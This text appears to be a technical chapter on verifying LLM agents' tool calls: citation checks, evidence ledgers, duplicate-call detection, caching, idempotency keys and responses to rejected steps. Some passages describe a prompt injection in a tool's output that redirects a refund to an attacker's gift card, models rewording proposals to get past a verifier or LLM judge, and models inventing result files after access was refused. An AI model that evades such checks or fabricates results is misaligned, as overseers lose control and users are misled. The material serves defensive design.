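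All these figures concern web pages, which are longer and less stable than the records in an agent's memory. Hirsch and colleagues studied a case closer to memory by checking what each agent wrote against the inputs it received. They sampled up to 200 sentences from each type of agent in three open-source research systems. Agents that condensed a single document made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the error rate was 62.0% for an agent that summarised all the documents from a search, and 70.8% for the agent that wrote research notes from those summaries.

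Hirsch and colleagues then told the agent that assembles the final report not to use uncited information, and gave it original excerpts instead of another agent's notes. Citation recall rose by 5% and precision by 3 to 7 percentage points, with no loss in report quality. The gain is modest, but it supports letting the model work from original records when it has to cite them.

### Citations chosen after the decision

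A cited record can support a proposal without having influenced it. In Kim's example, the "because" field comes after the action and its arguments. A language model writes its output in order, so it has already written "book_flight" and "Miami" when it starts on the reason. The finished proposal would look the same whether the model chose Miami because of the reading or chose it for some other reason and then picked a record that fits.

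Putting the "because" field first would make the model cite its evidence before giving its action. That may help, but it proves little about whether the evidence led to the action, since the model can be biased towards an action before it writes anything.

Research on cited text similarly distinguishes citations that a model produces while writing from citations that a system adds to finished text. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Saxena and colleagues that found a consistent trade-off between how many claims received a citation and how often the citations were correct. The comparison concerns citation quality and doesn't establish what led the model to its answer in either case.

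There is some evidence that models make claims that don't come from the sources they retrieve. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* checked claims against both cited and uncited search results and found some that none of the results supported. The paper suggests that the models may have drawn these claims from knowledge acquired in training. The unsupported claims also had the lowest scores for factual accuracy.

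The order in which the model chose its action and its evidence hardly matters for deciding whether to run a step. If the reading is 82°F and the threshold is 77°F, the booking is justified however the model arrived at it. But the order matters a great deal for explaining the step afterwards. Kim contrasts SCL's audit log with explanations invented after the fact, and describes the log as the decision process "recorded verbatim". That is accurate for Control, whose checks run in code, but not for the model, whose "because" field is only its own account. Kim accepts part of this limit, noting that the log can't show why the model proposed one plan and not another.

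A designer can test whether a record influenced the model by removing the record and querying the model again. If the model still proposes Miami with no Miami reading in its input, the reading wasn't necessary for that choice. The test requires an extra model call and can mislead when another record in the store supports the same action.

### Finding evidence the proposal left out

Suppose the store holds two Miami readings, 82°F from 12:03 and 76°F from 12:40, and the agent cites the earlier one to justify the flight. The cited record exists, its value matches, and 82°F is above the 77°F threshold, so every test up to and including support would pass. Only a search for other Miami records would find the newer reading, which rules the flight out.

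With typed records, this search is easy to code. The verifier fetches every reading for the same city and compares the most recent with the threshold. If the records are text, it first has to find passages that might be relevant to the claim, and it may miss some. The verifier also has to check whether the claim needs evidence that nobody has collected yet.

*Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) describes a method for this second task, for questions about long histories. In each round, a planner compares the evidence gathered so far with what the question requires. If something is missing, it writes new search requests, each describing the desired fact, the people or things involved, and broad topics. The retriever leaves out evidence it has already returned, and a verifier keeps only the candidates that help answer the question. The planner also sees its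 earlier searches, so it can avoid repeating them. Whether the method would find the 76°F reading depends on whether the planner searches for a later one.

*Cordon-MAS* (2026), a defence against planted documents, adds a separate check for contradictions. A language model receives the claims that an earlier auditor approved and labels them answerable, insufficient or conflicting. It must always label evidence from a single document insufficient. This rule makes sense when an attacker may have written the document, but it would block every booking by a travel agent with one weather service. The check also depends on the auditor, because a contradictory claim that the auditor rejected never reaches it.

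No search can guarantee that nothing is missing. The practical aim is to state the requirements, as ECLoop does by listing the evidence for each commitment, and then search for anything that might contradict the result.

### The Evidence Ledger and the Warrant Judge

Kim's *Pool-Gated Retrieval* (2026) applies these ideas to document retrieval, where a search can return a passage that is similar to the question but about something else. Before a passage can serve as evidence, a language model must confirm that the passage concerns both the right entity and the right field. For example, a passage about admissions at Crestwood College can't support a claim about employment among its graduates, however similar the wording.

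If a single search for a given entity and field finds no suitable passage, the system records a knowledge gap, and code then blocks repeated searches for that entity and field. This saves effort, but a badly worded query could miss a document that exists, and the system would still treat the information as absent.

*Pool-Gated Retrieval* tests the design with one question about six synthetic documents. The question asks for the graduate employment rates of two fictional institutions, but the documents give a figure only for Crestwood, 88%. Kim's system reported this figure and stated that the other was unavailable. The ordinary retrieval system it was meant to improve on did the same, but Kim's system also stored a record of the missing information. The paper nevertheless claims to eliminate invented answers of this kind "by structural design". This claim is too strong, because only a prompt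 instruction keeps the model that writes the answer from using outside knowledge, and the model could fail to follow it.

The test also shows a problem with similarity scores. The correct Crestwood passage scored 0.488, so the paper's example threshold of 0.50 for the precise search would have excluded it. The experiment presumably used a lower threshold.

By July 2026, Kim had concluded that the pattern-matching rules in earlier versions of this retrieval system inside SCL were the wrong tool for judging relevance. According to *Evidence-Obligation Pool-Gated Retrieval*, each rule the developers added after a failure built more subject-specific knowledge into the program, which made it less general without making it reliably correct. Kim attributes this to the rules checking the form of words, when relevance depends on their meaning.

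Debugging traces revealed five types of failure. The table describes each type according to the plain meaning of Kim's name for it, with examples from the college and travel tasks.

| Kim's name for the failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Surface-form synonym collapse | The program mishandles different wordings, such as "employment rate" and "share of graduates in work" |
| Raw chunk promotion | It stores a whole retrieved passage as an established fact |
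| Cross-entity score promotion | It accepts a passage about the wrong college because the similarity score is high |
| Premature finalization of compound queries | It finishes after finding one of two employment rates |
| Conditional branch over-retrieval | It looks up information for a branch of the instruction that doesn't apply |

The new design divides the work between a model and code. The Warrant Judge, an additional language model call during retrieval, checks whether two expressions mean the same thing, whether a passage is about the right entity, and whether a value belongs under a given heading. Code keeps the Evidence Ledger, a list of everything the agent has to find out during the current turn. Each entry is marked "pending", "found", "gap" or "reused gap". "Reused gap" presumably means that a request matches a gap the system has already recorded.

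The agent may finish only when every active entry has reached a final state:

finish is allowed ⇔ no active entry is pending

For the college question, the ledger would start with two pending entries. Finding the Crestwood figure settles one, but code still prevents the agent from finishing while the other is pending. When the search for the other figure fails, its entry is marked as a gap. The agent can then answer, but must say which figure is missing. This rule would stop the agent from finishing too early however the user phrased the question.

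The rule doesn't guarantee a well-supported answer, because an agent could finish with every entry marked as a gap. The ledger also can't enforce an obligation that was never entered, so if the system overlooked the second college, the agent could finish with just one figure. And the Warrant Judge is a model that can misread a passage, and the ledger would then record the mistake as "found".

*Evidence-Obligation Pool-Gated Retrieval* claims that the two mechanisms resolve all five failures for several kinds of question, without subject-specific rules. Its abstract gives no success rates and no error rate for the judge. It still makes sense to have code track which entries remain open and leave meaning to the judge, because code does such tracking reliably and the old rules had failed at judging meaning. The design's performance depends mainly on the judge's accuracy, which still needs to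 be measured on cases outside the debugging record.

### A well-supported step the task never asked for

Citation checks establish that a claim has evidence, but not that it is a reason to act. One example is the optional weather drawing in Kim's walk-through, which the instruction reserves for an "otherwise" case.

With two cities, these are the only possibilities:

| San Francisco hot? | Miami hot? | Branch that applies |
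|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both are hot |
| Yes | No | Only one is hot |
| No | Yes | Only one is hot |
| No | No | Neither is hot |

The table has no row for "otherwise". In the example, the third row applies, and the task calls only for a trip to Miami.

The model proposes the drawing because Miami is the warmer city. That reason could pass all five citation tests. Both readings exist, their values are correct, 82 is greater than 68, and no other record contradicts the comparison. But being warmer would matter only if the "otherwise" branch applied. Nobody tested the claim that needed support, which was that the instruction called for a drawing.

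SCL's final comparison with the instruction doesn't correct the mistake, because Control accepts the drawing as optional and safe. Kim applies a stricter standard in separate image-generation experiments. An episode succeeds only if the agent generates an image when the stated condition holds and generates none otherwise, so an unrequested drawing would count as a failure. A needless drawing does little harm, but the same gap could allow an unrequested email or payment.

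To close this gap, a proposal would have to cite the readings and the branch of the instruction that calls for the action. Code could then evaluate that branch's condition and reject the drawing. But a person or a model would first have to turn the user's sentence into explicit conditions, which is difficult when the sentence is badly worded. In this instruction, the "otherwise" can never apply, yet the user may have wanted a drawing in some case. Code can detect that the branch is unreachable, but only the user can clarify when it was meant to apply.

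## Detecting repeated and redundant tool calls

A verifier can look up whether an agent has made a call before, but it is harder to tell whether repeating it would be redundant. An agent that checks San Francisco's temperature twice in a minute will probably learn nothing from the second reading, while one that checks again just before booking may find that the weather has changed. A call the agent has never made can also be redundant, for example a search for a phone number it already has.

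### What makes a call redundant

*LAMB* (Ding, Li et al., 2026), a paper on agent memory, defines a redundant action as one that reveals nothing new, makes no change that matters to the task and meets no precondition for a later step. The judgment uses only what the agent could have known beforehand. Opening an empty cupboard isn't redundant if the agent couldn't have known it was empty.

The paper sorts redundant actions into five categories. The examples below apply them to the travel and email tasks.

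| Category | What the agent does | Example | Usually a literal repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-observation | Gathers a fact it has already observed | Querying Miami again a moment later | Yes |
| Unnecessary search | Keeps looking after finding its target | Searching a second address book after finding the contact | No |
| Unnecessary manipulation | Makes a change that is irrelevant or harmful | Drawing Miami's weather when no branch calls for it | No |
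| Failed retry | Tries again without fixing the cause of the failure | Looking up the same misspelt name | Yes |
| Repeated operation | Re-applies an effect that still holds | Setting a subject line to the text it already has | Yes |

Some actions seem to fit two categories, so the paper has rules for classifying them. Searching a container again after ruling it out, while the target is still missing, is a re-observation. Searching other containers after finding the target is an unnecessary search. Trying a locked door again without the key is a failed retry, and opening a door that is already open is a repeated operation.

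An exact repeat can also be useful. An agent that has to collect three objects may issue the same "pick up" command three times. Waiting and mining often take several identical steps, and an agent may need to look again after changing something. A retry is legitimate once the agent has dealt with whatever made the first attempt fail.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Redundant or Necessary?*, instead call a step redundant if the task would have succeeded without it. By that standard, opening the empty cupboard was redundant. This test suits the analysis of finished runs, but a verifier can't apply it before a call because the outcome of the run isn't known yet.

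### How often agents repeat calls

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured literal repeats on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks with many tool calls. It counted a loop whenever an agent repeated a call with the same arguments and got exactly the same result. With its full history in the prompt, the small open model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs. When the program summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, the rate rose to 57.3%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate rose from 34.0% to 47.1%, with summaries starting at 1,400 tokens.

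Runs with loops also failed more often. Under summarisation, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. The loops may have used up steps the agent needed, but hard tasks could also have caused both the loops and the failures.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether a record of the last call prevents a repeat. At 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs, they sampled the model's next action with and without that record in the prompt. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Over whole runs, however, repeats still occurred with the record present. Under summarisation, a quarter of runs repeated a call that was still in the prompt word for word, and adding a ledger of past actions to the summary left the loop rate at 62.7%. These results support checking for repeats in code, which doesn't depend on the model using the record.

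In the same experiments, 29.9% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned new information. A verifier that blocked every repeat would have withheld that information, though not all of it was necessarily useful.

Redundancy in the wider sense is even more common. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, Ding, Li and colleagues classed more than 49% of Qwen3-8B's actions as redundant without training on the tasks. The rate was 34.1% for PABU, an agent that keeps a written summary of its progress, and 16.4% for the paper's own agent. Failed retries alone made up 20.06% of PABU's actions. The paper attributes this to summaries that record what the agent did but not whether it failed or why. A verifier that reads a status field in each record would avoid that problem.

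### Building an exact-match detector

The simplest detector gives each call a key, a short piece of text that comes out the same whenever two calls are equivalent. Suppose an agent has already called get_weather for Miami in Fahrenheit. It now proposes the same tool with these arguments:

`{"units": "F", "city": " miami "}`

The detector works through the following steps.

1. It parses the arguments, so that line breaks and spacing between fields no longer matter.
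2. It fills in defaults. If the tool uses Fahrenheit unless told otherwise, a call that leaves out the units must get the same key as one that includes them.
3. It normalises each value by the rules for its type. Here it trims the spaces and puts the city in lower case.
4. It sorts the fields by name, which puts "city" before "units".
5. It joins the tool's name to the result, giving `get_weather:{"city":"miami","units":"F"}`.
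6. It looks for this key among the calls in the memory store. If the store has a successful call with the same key, the proposal is a repeat.

The earlier Miami call went through the same steps and has the same key, so the detector finds it. Each tool needs its own rules for the third step, because converting a city name to lower case is safe, but on many computers Report.txt and report.txt are different files.

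Small errors in deduplication code can do more harm than the repeated calls. AgentForge, a framework for building agents, includes a function that generates a key for each call in its documentation on *tool deduplication*. The function sorts the names of the top-level arguments and passes the list to `JSON.stringify`, JavaScript's standard routine for turning data into text, which drops any nested field whose name isn't on the list. A search with the arguments `{"filter":{"city":"Miami"}}` therefore gets the key `search:{"filter":{}}`. The same search for San Francisco gets the same key, so the second search would return the first one's result. The function works on the simple examples in the documentation, such as a calculator call, because none of them has nested arguments.

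The detector also has to search far enough back. The pilot in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) counts a call as a duplicate only if it directly follows an identical one. A separate rule covers longer sequences that recur at least three times. In one of Kim's examples, an agent queries Miami, then San Francisco, then Miami again. Neither rule would catch this repeat, because the Miami calls aren't adjacent and the pattern doesn't recur three times, but a lookup over the whole episode would.

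Calls that are still running need keys too. SCL can approve several calls in one pass, as when it queries both cities in Kim's walk-through. If a proposal contained the Miami query twice, a detector that checked only stored results would pass both. The program can prevent this by storing the key as "pending" before it runs the call.

Blocking repeated calls doesn't necessarily stop a model from proposing them. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, the model still proposed an already executed call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Task success barely changed, at 25.3% with an exact-duplicate blocker and 25.1% without. What the model receives after a block may partly explain this. Training worked better. Chen and colleagues used each looping call as a bad example and the agent's first later action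 that broke the loop as a good one. Training on these pairs reduced the share of tasks with a repeated proposal to 13.6%. It barely changed Qwen3-8B's success rate but raised that of two larger Qwen3 models by about seven points.

### Choosing the context in the key

A key made only from the tool and its arguments can't distinguish a pointless repeat from a useful one. SCL uses the key "(tool, arguments, salient context)", so a repeat counts as a duplicate only if the relevant circumstances are also the same. This fits Kim's definition of a redundant call as one with the same arguments in the same episode and no change of state to justify it. Kim doesn't specify which circumstances are salient, although that choice determines which calls Control blocks.

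A CodeGym task from *DeLoop* shows the difference. The agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool searches for the next unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. Qwen3-8B ran the search from row 3, column 0, three times and got the server at (3, 0) every time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. After the agent marks it, the same search can return a new server.

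| Context in the key | Search repeated before marking | Search repeated after marking |
|---|---|---|
| None | Blocked | Blocked, which stops useful work |
| Step number | Allowed, so the loop continues | Allowed |
| Set of marked servers | Blocked | Allowed |

Without context, the key is too broad, and the detector wrongly blocks some calls. Adding the step number makes every key unique, so the detector never finds a repeat. Adding the whole memory store would have the same effect, because the store grows with every call. The best context includes everything that can change the call's result and nothing else. For this search, that is the set of marked servers. A weather reading depends mainly on the time, and a contact lookup depends on the contents of the contact store.

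*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) follows this principle. Its router builds each key from the proposed action and fields such as the agent's location, its inventory, the state of known objects and the actions currently available. It leaves out the history and the step number because they change even when the agent is stuck. The designers chose the fields separately for each benchmark, and they would have to be chosen again for a new set of tools.

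The router also lets the same action run twice in the same state. At the third attempt, it passes control to a larger language model for at most two actions. Allowing a repeat is sensible for moves in a game, where an action may fail by chance, but not for payments.

### Matching calls by meaning

Exact matching fails when the argument is free text. A search for "Miami temperature now" and one for "how warm is it in Miami" have different keys but will probably return the same pages. To catch such near-duplicates, a detector can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares two queries u and v by the angle between their lists and treats them as duplicates if the similarity reaches a threshold θ:

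similarity(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|) ≥ θ

Similar queries can need different answers. Suppose "Miami weather today" has an invented similarity score of 0.91 with "current conditions in Miami" and 0.95 with "Miami weather tomorrow". A threshold of 0.90 would wrongly block the query about tomorrow, and one of 0.93 would still block it while letting the real duplicate through. Changing "today" to "tomorrow" changes the answer but lowers the score less than rewording the whole query does, so no threshold can block the duplicate and allow the query about tomorrow. The detector could compare dates, places and numbers exactly and use similarity only for the remaining words.

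The ICML 2026 study *Reducing Redundant Actions in ReAct Agents via Semantic Filtering* tested this kind of filter. The filter compares each action with earlier ones by embedding similarity. It skips duplicate calls and adds a message to the model's context to guide the next step. The experiments used HotpotQA's multi-document questions with Qwen2.5 and LLaMA models.

The filter raised F1, a measure of how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer, by up to 10% on a sample of the evaluation questions. It also reduced the number of language model calls by 5–6%, and the study reports efficiency gains of up to 17%. Filtering improved accuracy for the Qwen models but reduced it for the LLaMA models.

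The abstract doesn't give the sample size, embedding model or threshold, and "up to 10%" describes the best case, so the difference between the models is the more useful finding. The study suggests that redundancy interacts differently with each model's way of reasoning. LLaMA may have benefited from rephrased searches, or it may have responded badly to the message it received when a search was blocked, and each problem would need a different fix. A designer can't assume that a filter tuned on one model will help another.

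*CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, is more careful about what it blocks. It first compares actions using coarse signatures. Clicks of the same kind that land close together share a signature, while typed text must match in full after normalisation. Horizontal and vertical scrolling count as the same type of action. These signatures would often confuse different actions, so a match only triggers a second check. A language model is given the task, the current screenshot, the recent steps and the proposed action, and CANDID intervenes only if the model finds a loop or recommends a change of strategy. This allows some wasted clicks in order to avoid blocking useful ones. However, the same local model runs the agent and performs the second check, so if it misses a loop while acting, it may also miss it when asked.

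Models aren't yet reliable judges of redundancy in general. Hu and colleagues had six experts label the steps in 200 successful customer-service runs, some with artificial redundant steps added, which took about an hour per run. Three language models then tried to find the redundant steps. The best reported average was 24.88% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed steps and false alarms, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro with three steps of context on either side. GPT-5.4 may have done better, though. The DeepSeek figure is the simple average of its scores in the three domains, and the same calculation gives GPT-5.4 28.8% when it reads the whole run, not the 16.69% the paper reports. Even 28.8% is low, and the models could read what happened after each step, which a live verifier can't do.

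### How long a stored result stays good

Blocking a repeated read is safe only if the stored value is still current. How long a value stays current varies by tool. *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that an encyclopedia entry may stay valid for weeks, while a sensor reading or a share price can be out of date in seconds.

The usual solution is an expiry time for each tool, often called a time to live or TTL. The verifier treats a stored result as current only if

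time now − time of the record < TTL

If weather readings have a time to live (TTL) of ten minutes, a second query after three minutes is a repeat and one after fifteen is a fresh observation. A TTL is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for events that change the data. For example, a contact list may stay the same for a month and then change a second after the agent reads it.

A version number is more precise where the data source has one. The source increases the number with every change, and the verifier reuses the stored result only while the number is unchanged. *EMHO* (2026) uses a simpler signal in an agent that handles objects. Its guard skips a vision tool if the tool has recently succeeded and the environment has returned no new feedback since.

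*TVCACHE* (2026) applies the strictest condition, reusing a result only if the sandbox (the isolated computer in which the tools run) is in the same state as when the tool first produced that result. The system speeds up training, in which a model makes many attempts at the same task in parallel. Saving a copy of the sandbox after every call would be slow, so TVCACHE organises earlier calls as branching sequences and checks whether the whole sequence has occurred before, not just the last call. This works because every attempt starts from the same sandbox. It wouldn't work for a travel agent checking live weather, because the weather changes without any call from the agent.

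Kim gives an example of a reading that changes during a task. The agent should choose San Francisco if it is above 77°F. The first query returns 79°F, and a later one returns an updated 78°F. According to Kim, an agent that relies on the latest value may then choose New York because 78°F "falls below the threshold". This is a mistake, because both readings are above 77°F and lead to San Francisco. The example would work if the second reading were 76°F. A verifier that blocked the second query would then leave the agent with an outdated 79°F, and the agent would send the user to the wrong city.

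A repeat is therefore worthwhile when the expected loss from a stale value is greater than the cost of the call:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the value has changed enough to alter the decision, L is the loss from acting on the old value, and c is the cost of calling again. Suppose, for example, that a trip to the wrong city wastes $300 and a weather query costs one cent. For a half-hour-old reading of 79°F, p might be 5%. The expected loss is $15, so the agent should check again. For a one-minute-old reading of 95°F, p might be one in 100,000. The expected loss is 0.3 cents, which is less than the price of the query.

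With these costs, the agent should check again whenever p is above one in 30,000. Skipping a cheap call is rarely worth the risk just before an expensive step that can't be undone. The case for checking again is weaker when the call is slow or its result would take up much of the prompt. In practice nobody knows p exactly, and an expiry time is a rough substitute. A designer can improve on a single expiry time by setting a shorter one for readings near a threshold, or for any reading that a booking or payment depends on.

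The rule also treats any different reading as a real change. The weather tool in Kim's travel experiments returns "noisy but bounded values", so two queries can return different temperatures even if the actual temperature hasn't changed. An agent free to query San Francisco repeatedly at 76°F might eventually get 78°F and book the trip. For noisy tools, the program should set the number of readings in advance and average them.

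### Caches for tools whose data changes

A cache stores the result of each call and returns it when the same call comes again. Unlike a plain block, it gives the agent an answer, but it needs the same key and freshness rules. *Tool Cache Agent*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, presents ToolCacheAgent, a system that works out these rules automatically.

A language model reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and writes a caching plan. It classifies each tool as a read, which only returns information, or a write, which changes something. It labels each read as static, transient or not cacheable, and can give it an expiry time. For example, a calculator is static because its answers never change, while an order lookup is transient. For each write, the plan lists the reads whose results may become out of date and how the write's arguments correspond to theirs.

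Suppose the agent looks up order 17 and then deletes it. The plan links the order number in the deletion to the order number in the lookup, so the program removes every cached lookup for order 17 and keeps those for other orders. This removal is called invalidation. With only a one-hour expiry time, the cache could keep returning the deleted order for up to an hour.

The paper tested the rule on 582 tool calls from the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Invalidation reduced the number of calls that returned wrong results from 35 to 6. The remaining six came from side effects that don't appear in the arguments. The tool that modifies the items in an order also updates the customer's details, but it takes no customer number, so the program couldn't tell which customer record to remove from the cache. The paper reports 175 answers from the cache across the seven read tools.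 If these come from the run with invalidation, about 3% of the reused answers were still wrong. Developers could reduce these errors by listing each tool's side effects by hand or by letting the planner read the tool's code.

The savings depend on how often calls recur. The table gives the results for a ReAct agent with a cache large enough to hold everything. Each cell gives the result for Llama 3.3 70B first and Qwen 2.5 72B second.

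| Benchmark | Calls answered from the cache | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6.8%, 10.1% | 1.03×, 1.06× |
| Movie recommendation | 60.8%, 74.4% | 1.62×, 1.66× |
| ParallelQA | 43.1%, 43.9% | 1.69×, 1.33× |

Accuracy stayed the same in every case. Much of this reuse comes from different questions needing the same search. The 500 movie questions involve only 148 distinct queries, while HotpotQA's queries rarely repeat. The speed-ups are therefore weak evidence about agents that loop within one task.

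ToolCacheAgent also revises its plan when the cache becomes less useful. In a test that switched between the three benchmarks with limited memory, the average response took 12.44 seconds with no cache, 9.42 with a fixed plan and 8.99 with revisions, so most of the benefit came from having a cache. A cache can also slow an agent down. The τ-bench tools are simple stand-ins that answer in 6.7 milliseconds, and the cache lookup raised the average to 714 milliseconds. A verifier could skip the lookup for reads this fast.

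### When the repeated call is a write

A repeated read wastes time and money, but a repeated write can send a second email or charge a card twice. Caching and duplicate detection treat writes in opposite ways. ToolCacheAgent runs every write, because returning an old confirmation instead of sending a new email would be wrong. SCL's key covers all tools, so Control would block a second identical email unless the salient context had changed.

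Neither rule is right for every case. A user may want to pay the same person the same amount twice, and a key made from the tool and its arguments would block the second payment. If the model rewords an email before trying again, the new text gets a new key, so the check misses the repeat and the recipient receives both versions.

Some writes are harmless to repeat. Setting a thermostat to 70°F twice has the same effect as setting it once, a property called idempotence. Sending an email isn't idempotent, and the risk of sending a duplicate is greatest after a timeout. If the mail service doesn't reply, the request may never have arrived, or the service may have sent the email and its reply got lost. The memory store doesn't show which happened, because the program can record only that it received no reply. Kim's suggestion of retrying a failed call after a delay is safe for a weather query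 but could send the email twice.

An idempotency key, which identifies one intended action, makes the retry safe if the service supports it.

1. Before sending anything, the program creates an identifier for this email and stores it with the status "pending".
2. It sends the request with the identifier attached.
3. The connection times out, and the program changes the status to "outcome unknown".
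4. It sends the same request again with the same identifier.
5. If the service has already handled that identifier, it returns the original confirmation and sends nothing. If the first request never arrived, it sends the email now.

Each intended action gets its own identifier, so two deliberate payments can both go through, while a retry keeps the original identifier. The program has to assign the identifier, because a model that wrote a new one with each attempt would remove the protection. The program also has to save it before the call. Kim's pseudocode stores the result only after the tool returns, so if the program crashed after the flight was booked but before the result was stored, the restarted agent would find no stored result and might book the flight again.

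Not every service accepts such keys, and those that do may keep them only for a limited time. Without a key, the agent should check whether the first attempt took effect before it tries again, for instance by looking in the sent folder or the list of bookings. The verifier must allow this read even if the agent made an identical one a minute earlier, because the attempted write may have changed the result. If the agent can't check whether the write took effect, the verifier should hold the retry for a person to decide.

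## What happens after a rejection

When a verifier rejects a step, the program has to decide what the agent does next. The model may propose the same step again if the program doesn't explain the rejection. With an explanation, it may correct the mistake, or it may propose a version of the step that passes the verifier with the mistake still in it.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
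|---|---|---|
| Return the stored result | A repeated read whose stored value is still current | The model overlooks the result again |
| Send the reason and ask for a new proposal | A fault the model can fix, such as a missing citation | Endless resubmission |
| Approve part of the plan and defer the rest | Some steps are ready and others depend on their outcome | Circumstances change before the deferred step runs |
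| Ask a person | A step that needs permission, or a question the records can't settle | Delay, or approval without proper reading |
| Stop | No permitted step can reach the goal, or the agent has hit a limit | An unfinished task |

SCL covers most of these. Kim lets Control approve a whole plan, defer parts of it, or write a question into memory for the model to resolve on the next pass. In his email task, the agent stops if the recipient is missing. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) adds two responses to failure, switching to another tool or skill and going back to an earlier state.

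Returning a stored result works best when the result is informative. AgentForge returns stored results for duplicate calls, and its *Tool Call Deduplication* page lists empty results among the causes of repeated calls. If the program returns the same empty result, the model has nothing new to act on, so the reply should also state that the search has already run and found nothing.

When it's unclear whether a write succeeded, the program can run a read instead of repeating the write. The wrapper in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) checks whether the intended result already holds, and the agent retries only if it doesn't.

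A system that asks a person to approve an action needs a precise record of what that person approved. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for tool calls whose rules are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In its example, an instruction hidden in a tool's output leads a shop's agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The verifier denies the call, tells the agent to ask the customer, and allows a new call once the customer has confirmed. The confirmation covers a single use of that action with those arguments, and it lapses if the relevant records change before the call is made.

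### What a useful rejection contains

Take again the case in which the model cites Miami's 82°F to justify a flight, although a newer reading from 12:40 is 76°F. San Francisco is at 68°F. A bare refusal would tell it only that the call did not run. A useful one would contain three things:

- **The rule:** a booking needs a latest reading above 77°F for the destination.
- **The record that triggered it:** Miami, 76°F, 12:40.
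- **What Control would accept:** neither city is hot, so the instruction calls for the email.

The third item takes the most work because code has to evaluate the other branches of the instruction. If the code can't do that, the message can at least state whether the model should change the arguments, gather missing evidence, ask someone or give up.

One component can reject a result and another can explain why. *Constraint-Aware Corrective Memory for Language-Based Drug Discovery Agents* (2026) describes an agent in which a fixed audit decides whether a set of candidate molecules meets the requirements. If the set fails, a separate diagnoser works out why and which repair to try first.

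### How models respond to the reason

Sankar and colleagues compared bare refusals with refusals that named the failed rule and gave a hint. They ran five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks each.

| Result | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions that later ran properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

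Models repeated refused actions less often when the refusals were explained. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, went from 1.9 attempts per refused action to 1.4. Explanations also led to a statistically significant increase in recovered actions, but not in completed tasks. Without any verifier, the models completed 72.7% of tasks, significantly more than with unexplained refusals but not significantly more than with explained ones. The low recovery rates are partly appropriate, because some refused actions broke rules that no correction could satisfy.

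A verifier can also look for ways to correct a refused call. After the runs, Sankar and colleagues searched for small edits that would make each refused call acceptable. Only 252 of the 1,613 refusals were due to the values of the arguments. In the other cases, the agent needed to complete an earlier step, get the customer's approval or use a different tool, or should not have made a call at all. The search found a provably acceptable edit for 88 of the 252, usually in a few milliseconds. Most of these edits sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never saw the edits, so their effect on task success is unknown.

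The position of the message reporting a failure matters for some models. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied how models react to failed tool calls. When the program removed the failed call from the history and described the failure in the user's earlier message, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after errors it couldn't fix. Even with the sentence "Do not call any tool again." added, it stopped in 0 of 60 cases. With a new user message after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same weakness, but across the other models the two placements worked about equally well on average.

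A message that clearly rules out further attempts can also prevent invented results. Woo and colleagues ran a coding agent on tasks in which a data service refused access. With guidance to stop and tell the user, the agent reported the problem after a single request in all 12 runs. Without that guidance, Qwen3-8B made 7.7 requests on average and Qwen3-32B made 3.8, and they invented result files in 33% and 50% of their runs, respectively. The sample is small, but the agent's situation is much like that of one that receives a final refusal from a verifier.

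Naming acceptable alternatives also seems to help. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment in which this raised one model's successful repairs from 14 to 36 of 50 tasks. But small changes in wording can mislead a model. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had to retry a call with its original idempotency key while a second key was also available. It used the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. A program can fill in the key itself so that the model doesn't have to choose.

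### How a gate creates a loop

SCL's pseudocode stores nothing after a plain refusal, so the model can resubmit the same proposal. Adding a branch that stores the reason for the refusal would put that reason in the model's input, though the model may still not use it.

A reason can also help the model evade the check, for instance by rewording a duplicate email or lowering the threshold in a predicate. With an LLM judge, persistence alone may be enough. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a bad proposal 10% of the time and each rewording gets an independent verdict. The chance that at least one of five attempts passes is

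1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Real verdicts on similar proposals aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower. The program can limit the problem by counting together all attempts with the same purpose, such as emailing a particular person, however they are worded. ECLoop similarly allows at most three postponements per target. The program can also refuse to consult the judge again until the evidence has changed.

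A citation rule can cause a loop on the first call. Suppose the agent needs San Francisco's temperature and every proposal must cite a record that supports it, but the store holds only the goal, the 77°F threshold and an empty set of observations.

| Pass | Citation for the weather query | Control's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Rejects it because it has no citation |
| 2 | San Francisco's temperature | Rejects it because no such record exists |
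| 3 | The 77°F threshold | Rejects it because the threshold doesn't show that the reading is missing |

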